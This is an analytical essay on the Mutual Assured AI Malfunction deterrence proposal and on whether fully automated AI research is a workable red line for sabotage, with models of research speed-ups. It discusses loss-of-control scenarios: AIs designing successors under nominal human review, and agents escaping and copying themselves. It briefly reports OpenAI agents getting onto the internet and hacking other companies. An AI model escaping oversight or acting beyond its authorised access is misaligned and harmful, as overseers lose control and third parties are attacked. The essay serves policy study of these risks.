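# Mutual assured AI malfunction and whether AI deterrence needs a danger threshold

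## What the 2025 proposal says

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states. Any country that tried to dominate all others by building a far superior AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should keep countries from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

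The strategy has three parts, according to the summary that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gave at publication: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Governments would track high-end AI chips and guard model weights (the files that hold a trained model) like classified intelligence, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the country, for instance by bringing it into the armed forces and by making chips at home, so that an invasion of Taiwan would not cut off the supply. Michael Mazarr, who works with the American policy research institute RAND, is among the proposal's main critics. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he treats deterrence as the linchpin of the strategy.

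The 2025 proposal opposes an earlier one for an American "Manhattan Project". In a podcast that Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks described the earlier plan, in which the United States would widen its lead, build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. He thought this no longer looked sound because the Chinese and American programs had drawn close and nobody could hide such a project. Satellites would see the data center, and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing.

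### From a rival's success to sabotage

A nuclear power can now deter even a much stronger enemy because it can retaliate. In the podcast, Hendrycks worries that a rival state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could use AI-driven weapons research to take that ability away, for example through a working missile defense or sensors that make the oceans transparent and expose nuclear submarines. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, emphasizes speed more than any single weapon. It argues that the leading state would develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone could counter them. That state would then hold a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure anyone, and in the paper's example, Russia would have no reason to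 believe such a promise from the United States.

Here, one state's lead in AI threatens the others. A state can tolerate a rival's very capable AI if its own is nearly as good.

The rival could also lose control of the AI it has built. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is most likely during an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems would design their own successors with little human oversight. A system that nobody can stop endangers every country, so even the builder's allies would have reason for alarm.

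Together, the two cases give other governments reason to object whether or not superintelligence can be controlled, so they do not have to settle that question, on which experts disagree. The two cases do not cover every possibility, though. If several states had agreed in advance to share a superintelligence's benefits, it might threaten none of them, and Hendrycks allows in the podcast that states might tolerate a project on those terms.

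A state also needs the means to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja hold that frontier AI projects are easy to damage. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories guard their information poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an attacker might not have to touch the data center, since disabling the power plant beside it would be enough. Developers could harden their projects, but that would take time and effort they need to stay competitive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also warns that data centers may draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival, a motive that doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

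The proposal argues that states with the motive and means to disable a threatening AI project will do so, or threaten to, and that a government that foresees this will not bid for dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that this assumes the country that is behind prefers the risk of war to domination by its rival, and the country that is ahead prefers slowing down to war. If both assumptions hold, the two countries can settle into constrained development without fighting.

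Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that governments will go as far as sabotage. A leader would have to be confident that the rival's AI was about to bring domination, and would have to act while the world still regards training an AI as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when little is at stake, and that norms will follow once officials grasp the danger. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Their reply is a good answer on whether states will prepare for sabotage, but a weaker one on whether a head of government will order it.

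### What deterrence requires

Deterrence makes an act less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists the conditions this requires. There must be a line that the other side cannot avoid crossing if it goes ahead, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it. The other side must believe that the state has both the means and the will to respond. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the people making the decision must be weighing one against the other. Abecassis uses American policy on Taiwan as an example. The line is an invasion, and the threat is military intervention and economic damage, even though Washington deliberately leaves open what it would do.

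Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that an attempt will fail, as Defense Priorities explains in an overview of the concept. Deterrence by punishment convinces the adversary that the resulting harm will outweigh the gains, even if the attempt succeeds. Arming a threatened ally is an example of denial, and economic sanctions after an invasion are an example of punishment.

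Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) begins as deterrence by denial. The prospect of a ruined project is meant to discourage a state from pursuing it, and the first measures proposed, such as covert interference with training, would damage little else. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's commentary on the proposal, objects that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival wrecks, so it has little reason not to try.

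Suppose a government values dominance at a hundred times the cost of the project, and the only penalty for trying is that the project may fail. If it weighs only the expected payoff, it will go ahead unless sabotage works more than 99 times in 100. Real leaders are often more cautious, as Abecassis notes, and the near-certain loss of a huge investment might deter them even if sabotage worked less often than that. But Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay projects more often than it ends them. The deterring state would then have to threaten harm beyond the AI program, up to general hostilities. That would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable.

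Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race regardless, but they think the threat would still be useful. It would steer the racer away from its riskiest methods and force it to divert resources from research to protection. If the racer ignored repeated warnings, the other states would at least know they were facing a determined rival. This aim is more modest than deterrence in Abecassis's sense and closer to slowing and containing a rival, which makes the proposal easier to defend.

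Strategists also distinguish preemption, a strike on an enemy who is about to attack, from prevention, a strike on an enemy who is growing stronger and might attack or dictate terms later. Writers on MAIM use both terms. The 2025 paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption and compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development. By the usual definitions that effort was prevention, since Iran had no bomb to launch. The choice of word matters because anyone who claims to be preempting an attack also claims that the danger is imminent, and must have some way of telling.

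### MAIM beside nuclear deterrence

The acronym alludes to MAD, mutual assured destruction, the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union during much of the Cold War. Each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from surprise attack, for example in submarines, to destroy the other even after being hit first. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. MAD is a pure case of deterrence by punishment, because whichever side fired first could expect to be destroyed in return and so had nothing to gain by firing.

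Wildeford and Delaney list seven factors that they think make MAD work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and are unsure about the other three: survival of the means to respond, success of the response, and control over the technology.

| Factor | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A launch is unmistakable | No single AI advance plainly calls for a response |
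| Visibility | States see missiles coming in time to react | Projects may be hidden or dispersed, and outsiders may misjudge them |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Survival of the means to respond | Very likely | Unclear |
| Success of the response | Very likely | Unproven; developers can rebuild or move |
| Control over the technology | Warheads stay inert until people launch them | Advanced AI may escape control |
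| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that comparisons of this sort judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, which it does not rely on. A state disrupts a rival's project when it sees an imminent threat, even if nobody has attacked first, so it doesn't need a second-strike force that can survive an attack. The target also doesn't have to know who is responsible, because the likelihood that a project will fail discourages investment in it whoever causes the failure. A defender of the paper, commenting under an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, adds that Wildeford and Delaney seem to picture AIs attacking each other, whereas MAIM is about states attacking AI projects, which a country can do even after its own project has been destroyed.

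The reply succeeds on attribution and on surviving a first strike. The row on control arguably counts for MAIM, since fear of an uncontrollable AI is one of the motives for sabotage. That leaves the red line, visibility, the odds of success and shared understanding. Even the commenter defending MAIM under the essay concedes that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage works make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thinks neither is much of a problem while security is terrible and frontier data centers are few.

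The reply also has a drawback, because a state that relies on preemption cannot wait. A rival that has reached superintelligence may be beyond sabotage, whereas a nuclear power's response is as terrible after an attack as before one. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD for this reason. The Cold War peace rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, while MAIM would use first strikes as its means of enforcement. Hendrycks has been relaxed about the difference, saying in the podcast that the acronym is mostly an allusion, and he and Khoja base their case on features peculiar to AI. But without retaliation, MAIM depends almost entirely on states seeing the danger in time.

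MAIM may not need the saboteur to retaliate, but it does need the saboteur to accept the risk that the victim will. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance. A covert attack would lower the risk of retaliation by hiding who was responsible, but it would also make the warning less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early, mild sabotage, the lower steps of what they call an escalation ladder, to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that does not know who did the damage, or thinks it was an accident, does not receive that warning.

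### Forecast or recommendation

MAIM can be read as a claim about how states will behave or about how they should. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the two, and the defender in their comments agrees that it could have been clearer. The paper supports both readings, since one section presents MAIM as the default condition among AI powers and the next explains how to maintain it. The authors also say that they are not calling for attacks.

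Read as a forecast, the proposal claims that governments able to cripple a rival's AI project will do so, or threaten to, once they see that project as a danger to their survival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI policy, includes a regime in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI development. It allows that this regime may be the default and adds that the threat alone could lead states to police themselves. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the proposal's authors, tries to make the forecast vivid for American readers by putting Beijing in the lead and asking how the United States would respond. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, gave one answer in September 2026. He urged Washington to begin preparing for possible attacks on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching artificial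 general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

One official's advice is weak evidence of what a government will do, and other evidence points the other way. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was acting as though a decisive moment were near. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks had said from the start that the paper described where the world might be later, once more officials took powerful AI seriously, and that China was not yet thinking this way. The governments' current behavior therefore does not refute the forecast, but the forecast depends on officials changing their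 minds, and the paper gives no date by which it should be judged wrong if they have not.

As a recommendation, MAIM would have states keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would replace a "default regime of unstructured preemption" with a steadier one that includes agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and inspections. States would not harden their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They would build data centers away from cities so that an attack on one would not cut off residents' power. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm has pressed policymakers to carry out the strategy, which leaves little doubt that its backers intend it as a recommendation as well as a prediction.

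Even for people who dislike sabotage, there is some logic in the recommendation to keep projects vulnerable to mild measures, because it lets rivals hold severe ones in reserve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert means, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Someone who accepts the forecast that states will be tempted to attack each other's AI projects can still reject the advice and try to make such attacks pointless instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to preempt each other's progress. Wildeford and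 Delaney mention a harsher option, in which the United States hardens and conceals its projects and promises massive retaliation against anyone who strikes them. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

These alternatives assume different things about how the danger will arrive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute hegemony. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a sudden jump will open a wide gap, and say a state could advance in steps too small to justify a response. The defender who replied under their essay argues that if AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability, and that a recursion would be a discernible event.

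Some of the argument seems to hold whether AI develops slowly or quickly. A data center is as easy to damage in either case, and an AI that escapes control is a problem for everyone however it came about. Other steps are less secure. A strategic monopoly requires a gap that opens faster than rivals can close it, and a threat to preempt requires that someone can tell when the danger has become imminent. The question is which parts of the argument need a recognizable danger point.

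## Fully automated AI research as the trigger

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, the event or level of activity that would set off the response. MAIM's main proposed trigger is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. This is much the same as recursive self-improvement, an older term that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for AI research that needs no human intervention. In November 2026, AISI's *Technical primer* described companies as still short of full automation. Their AI agents wrote code, ran experiments and sometimes tested ideas of their own, while people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

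*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates a recursion with arithmetic. Suppose a developer has an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human pace, and makes 10,000 copies of it. Together they would do the work of a million people. Progress would still be limited by the wait for experiments, which compete for a limited stock of chips. The paper supposes an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into one year.

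Hendrycks used larger numbers in the podcast with Frazier and colleagues. He guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers in March 2025 and imagined it with 100,000 AI researchers, working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A state that started such a process might have superintelligence a year later. A recursion could start abruptly because a developer can copy an AI. A human researcher needs years of training, but a developer with one AI that can do the whole job can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough chips.

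### Why the authors chose a recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is the most plausible route to a strategic monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since their AI programs are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would make a lead of months worth far more. If two equally advanced countries started recursions six months apart, and a recursion made research ten times faster, the first would make five years of progress while the second made half a year's. The second country could then start its own recursion and be only about six months behind by the calendar, but during those months its opponent's AI would be several years ahead, measured at today's pace of progress. Whether that is long enough to dominate a nuclear power depends on how fast the leader can turn research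 into working weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a recursion as a plausible way for a developer to lose control of its AI. AISI points out that as AI systems do more of the research, each generation shapes the next one more, and progress could outrun people's ability to measure what the systems can do and to test safeguards. A flaw in one generation could then pass to its successors before anyone noticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that competition could make states tolerate even a very high chance of losing control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, highlights this warning in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* and adds that companies have the same motive.

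So one trigger covers both dangers. It also refers to something a developer does, which is easier to describe than a degree of intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" would have too little content to influence a rival. A fleet of AIs designing the next generation is more concrete, and they say most of the leading companies are planning for one. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

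In a post on X that MIRI's David Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He added that a recursion would probably take months and that other states could detect and sabotage it. If any of that is wrong, a state will either learn of the recursion too late or be unable to disrupt it.

Abecassis answers that a recursion might move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. Even months could leave too little time. If a government needed three months to confirm what it was seeing and act, research sped up tenfold would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. Jason Ross Arnold also argues, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that reliable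 observation is harder than proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction acknowledge.

### Whether a state could avoid the line

Abecassis sets seven conditions for deterrence, the first of which is that a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. MAIM has trouble with several of these conditions, but Abecassis considers the lack of a good red line the major problem. Nuclear deterrence easily meets the first condition because, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, its red line is the nuclear attack itself. MAIM is meant to prevent projects that could upset the balance of power, and a recursion is only one way to upset it. Hendrycks mentioned others to Frazier and colleagues, including an AI that could locate nuclear submarines, which would be destabilizing even if people had led all the research behind it. He also expected states to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence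 through "some really rapid AI research and development", which need not be fully automated.

The trigger therefore fails the test when the test is applied strictly, but MAIM may not need to meet so strict a standard. Hendrycks calls a recursion the most credible path to superintelligence, which leaves room for others, but a state that avoided recursion would presumably have to use slower methods. If rivals could keep up, the state might reach superintelligence without gaining a monopoly, and they would have less reason to attack. On this view, the trigger only has to cover the routes that are fast enough to leave everyone else behind, and it would do so if full automation were far faster than anything short of it.

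Even if every route led through a recursion, Abecassis would still object that the line comes very late. In nuclear policy, "breakout" is the final dash from permitted activity to a weapon, and Abecassis thinks the equivalent gap in AI is extremely short. Letting AI agents develop software on their own is considered acceptable, yet similar agents might soon produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A company could also approach the line without meaning to, because a model built to excel at programming will probably be good at AI research too. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, in which case they would use earlier ones.

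### Hard cases

Because the definition requires full automation, a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research work and people do the rest would still count as doing AI-assisted research, even though that research could be very fast.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up research. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly, and the steps of research happen one after another. If experiments take up a share *e* of the time in ordinary research, and AI does a share *a* of the human work, the speed-up is 1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)). If experiments take no time, 95% automation makes research 20 times faster, twice the tenfold speed-up the paper uses to illustrate a full recursion. The paper's lower figure implies that something other than human labor is limiting the research. If a tenth of the time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, full automation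 makes research ten times faster, and 95% automation makes it about seven times faster.

| Share of human work done by AI | Speed-up if only human work takes time | Speed-up if experiments take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9 times |
| 100% | No limit from human work | 10 times |

If experiments limit progress, the laboratory with 95% automation would make a decade's progress in about 17 months, and the full recursion would make it in 12. A rival would then have nearly as much to fear just before full automation as just after it. If human work is the only limit, automating the last few percent brings an enormous jump in speed, and full automation is a sensible trigger. The more cautious the authors' estimate of the speedup from recursion, the less full automation looks like a threshold.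 The model is crude, since real tasks overlap and the last 5% may include the hardest work.

It also matters which 5% of the work people still do. If they choose the goals and decide which results to trust, they can steer the research, but if they only replace broken servers and sign purchase orders, the laboratory is effectively running a recursion. A percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases. For example, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That is three quarters of the total, but a rival can't tell from it who makes the important decisions. Some researchers prefer a scale to a single point, and The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes one with five levels of self-improvement.

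People could keep approving every step after they no longer understand what they are approving. In 2024 a group of international scientists suggested a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which takes up their suggestion, notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Faster research makes meaningful approval harder. If AI made research 30 times faster, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review. A laboratory that hired no extra reviewers could still truthfully say that a person had approved every change, even though reviewers would have two minutes for a decision that used to get an hour.

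Mowshowitz would not accept that as control, since people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have lost it. AISI's definition of full automation supports a similar conclusion, because it depends on whether the process needs human intervention, and a process can have human reviewers without needing them. One test is whether the research would change if the reviewers approved everything automatically. If it would not, the laboratory is already running a recursion. The company could run that test itself, but a foreign government would struggle to. OpenAI wants to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop, and a rival would have to judge whether those people had any real influence.

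*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends limiting both how much authority a project gives to AI and how much AI may speed up its work. These limits would cover the laboratory at 95% and the one with helpless reviewers, both of which a test of full autonomy might miss, but someone would still have to decide where to set them.

A full recursion on a small number of chips meets the definition but poses less immediate danger. A university group might have AIs do all of its research, but on so little hardware that they advance more slowly than the people at a leading company. The project would not give its country a monopoly, and a foreign government would find it hard to justify an attack. Hendrycks's red line refers to thousands of AIs, so it seems to exclude such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja write of a "huge fleet" but do not say how big it has to be. Size is also an unreliable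 guide to danger, because the same number of AIs could work quickly or slowly depending on their chips.

The slow project is also risky. People would have more time to notice trouble and step in, but the AIs would still be designing their successors without supervision. If the method worked, its owner could move it to a large data center and soon have a fast recursion. A rival that waited for this would lose most of its warning time, but if it struck earlier, it might be attacking an experiment that would have failed anyway.

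The definition also leaves open who owns the AIs. Suppose one company's AIs design new models, another's write and grade the training problems, and a third's run the experiments. No single company has automated the whole process, but together their AIs do all the research, and each improvement can speed up the next. People would still negotiate the contracts between the companies, and these negotiations might slow the cycle or become a formality. A state considering sabotage would have no single project to warn against or disable. Its rival's government might not even know how much of the research had been automated.

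Private ownership also weakens the threat. Abecassis suggests that governments may let companies continue toward superintelligence for fear that intervening would hurt their country's chance of winning. A threat meant to stop a government from starting a recursion has little effect if no government ever decides to start one. MAIM's defenders could treat a country's whole AI industry as one project and hold its government responsible, but then ordinary business between AI companies would begin to look like preparation for a recursion.

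### Dangers that need no recursion

As Abecassis notes, an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists fully autonomous AI research as one of several "critical capabilities". The others include highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, either of which AI could acquire while people still led its development. Hendrycks did not think every such capability should prompt sabotage. He told Frazier and colleagues that AI with expert knowledge of viruses would mainly help terrorists and other rogue actors, so the great powers would have reason to cooperate in keeping such AI from them. He thought some cyber capabilities might give states a motive to attack each other's projects.

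*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes ways of losing control that don't involve a recursion. People could lose it gradually by coming to depend on AI. As Mowshowitz explains the argument, if anyone who held back from using AI became uncompetitive, people would soon hand over control voluntarily. A company might let AI manage its purchasing because its competitors do, and a ministry might let AI draft its plans. Each step would seem reasonable, but after some years nobody would know enough to take the work back.

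The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, also doubts that control would vanish overnight. It is concerned with AI models that exceed their authorized limits until their operators can no longer prevent or contain the results. IST's *Q&A* (2026) compares this loss of control to a character's bankruptcy in Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, which happened gradually and then suddenly.

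Sabotage is a poor remedy for growing dependence on AI, because there would be no single project to disable and the state considering sabotage would probably be growing dependent too. MAIM could even add to the pressure to rely on AI. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks hoped that states would give up the race to superintelligence and compete in areas such as robotics, chipmaking and drones. That would be safer than a race for dominance, but it could still reward the states that handed the most work to AI.

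Control could also fail if somebody releases a single dangerous agent. An agent loose on the internet might gather resources and copy itself, and Mowshowitz thinks people might not be willing to do what it would take to undo this. Such an agent would not need to be able to design a better AI. People were still setting the direction of AI research in 2026 when agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and later hacked other companies, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026).

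An attack on the data center where such an agent began might come too late, because copies could be running elsewhere. The nonproliferation part of the strategy offers more protection, since it would have developers guard model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. Deterrence can reasonably leave some dangers to other parts of the strategy, but guarding the weights mainly prevents theft and does little to stop a careless developer from releasing a dangerous agent of its own.

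## Whether research automation arrives suddenly or gradually

A recursion is a good trigger for sabotage only if something important changes at or near full automation. People who disagree about whether that change will be sudden often have different quantities in mind. One is AI capability, or what the best systems can do. Another is the power gap between states, or how far the leader could impose its will on everyone else. A third is the probability that people will lose control of an AI system. Any one of these could rise gradually while another rose suddenly. A rival's reason to attack comes from the power gap and the risk of losing control, not from capability alone.

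### Capability, power and control

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, combines the results of many tests into one index. The best score on it began rising faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It has since risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while models of the older kind have gained only 6 points a year. The index has no natural unit, though, so five points near the top may matter far more or far less militarily than five points near the bottom.

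A smooth rise in AI capability can still produce a sudden change in power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI could give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example by destroying critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A strategic monopoly would also upset the nuclear balance.

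Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea and needs only one to survive to retaliate. If its rival has a 50% chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, it has about one chance in a thousand of finding all ten. That chance rises to 11% if the rival has an 80% chance of finding each submarine, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Even if the sensors improve steadily, most of the change in the balance of power comes at the end. A navy that noticed the trend could make the change more gradual by putting more submarines to sea or making them quieter, if it had time.

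A sudden jump in capability would hardly change the power gap if several countries made it at about the same time, or if the leader then needed years to turn its discoveries into weapons. For example, a state whose AI designs a missile defense in a week could still need years to build it.

The risk of losing control depends on both what AI can do and how well people can oversee it. Suppose a developer's checks miss a dangerous flaw in one generation of models out of every hundred. The yearly risk is then 1% with one new generation a year and almost 10% with ten. If the checks become hurried and miss a flaw in one generation out of twenty, the yearly risk with ten generations is about 40%. The risk can grow this way even if no single generation is a great leap. Hendrycks and colleagues class steering a rapidly evolving population of AIs as a "wicked problem", one that changes as people try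 to solve it, so that safeguards would have to evolve along with the AIs. The risk could also fall as capability rises, if developers used better AI for oversight.

Automated research affects all three quantities because it changes how fast capability grows.

### Why the last tasks matter so much

The model used earlier to compare 95% automation with a full recursion treated AI's share of the work as almost instant. Suppose instead that AI does a share *f* of the research work *s* times as fast as people would, and that people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take a year now takes 1 − *f* years for the human part and *f*/*s* years for the AI's part. So:

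overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl used the same reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings smaller and smaller gains.

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating half the work only doubles the speed of research, because the human half of a one-year project still takes six months. Automating 90% makes research about nine times faster, and automating 99% makes it about 50 times faster. Full automation makes it 100 times faster, so automating the last 1% of the work adds about as much speed as automating the first 99%.

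| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The faster the AI is, the more abruptly research speeds up in the last stage of automation. If AI is ten times as fast as people, going from 90% to full automation nearly doubles the speed of research. If it is 1,000 times as fast, the same step multiplies the speed by about a hundred. Up to 75% automation, though, the AI's speed makes little difference, because the work still done by people limits how fast the project can go.

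This is the best mathematical argument for the threshold picture, the view that danger jumps at a recognizable point. But the formula relates speed to the share of work automated, not to time, so whether the jump is sudden depends on how that share grows. Suppose two laboratories have each automated half of their research with AI that is 100 times as fast as people. Each year, AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work in the first laboratory and half of the work people still do in the second.

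| Year | First laboratory: share automated | Speed-up | Second laboratory: share automated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 75% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.8 | 93.8% | 14 |
| 4 | 90% | 9.2 | 96.9% | 24 |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 98.4% | 39 |

The first laboratory speeds up fairly little for four years and then elevenfold in one. The second is faster for most of the period but has no such jump. Its speed nearly doubles at first and then grows a little less each year, and it never reaches full automation.

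I would expect research automation to arrive more or less gradually if the remaining tasks are the hardest ones, as they tend to be when a company automates the easy work first. A sudden arrival is more likely if the remaining tasks all depend on one general skill that AI lacks. Judging which experiments are worth running might be such a skill, and an AI that acquired it could take over many of the last tasks at once.

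The formula also leaves out a good deal, including the wait for experiments and for the chips they need. As in the earlier model, this wait would cap the speed-up even if AI did all the human work, though the cap might rise if better researchers needed fewer experiments.

Automation also creates work for people. A laboratory that automates 90% of its research might finish a project nine times as fast. If supervising the AI takes a tenth of the time the original project took, the speed-up falls to less than fivefold. When AI makes some kinds of work very cheap, researchers also do more of them, and may run analyses that nobody would have paid a person to do. This raises AI's share of all the work without speeding up the work that mattered before.

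### Whether progress feeds on itself

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up at one level of automation. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, the speed-up keeps changing. Economists who model this feedback look at software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a given set of chips. A developer that doubles it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

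Each software improvement enlarges the AI workforce, but ideas also get harder to find, so the next improvement takes more research than the last. Suppose that AIs do all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is more than 1, the growth of the workforce outweighs the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is less than 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before.

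In this model each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. Say the first takes six months. With *r* at 1.2, the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8. With *r* at 0.8, they take 7.1 and 8.5 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about three years with *r* at 1.2 and twelve with *r* at 0.8. Early on, however, telling the two apart would mean distinguishing a five-month doubling from a seven-month one using noisy measurements. Although the model has a sharp threshold at *r* = 1, a state could cross it a year or more before anyone could tell.

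In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range covers everything from a quick fade to a very fast takeoff. Allowing for other uncertainties, they guessed that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a recursion, a decade of progress in a year, is therefore near the fast end of these estimates, though far from the most extreme possibility.

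Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon a shortage of chips would hold back a growing AI workforce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They asked whether researchers and computing power are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, so that each is of little use without the other. The two were substitutes in their basic model but complements in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the best AI systems.

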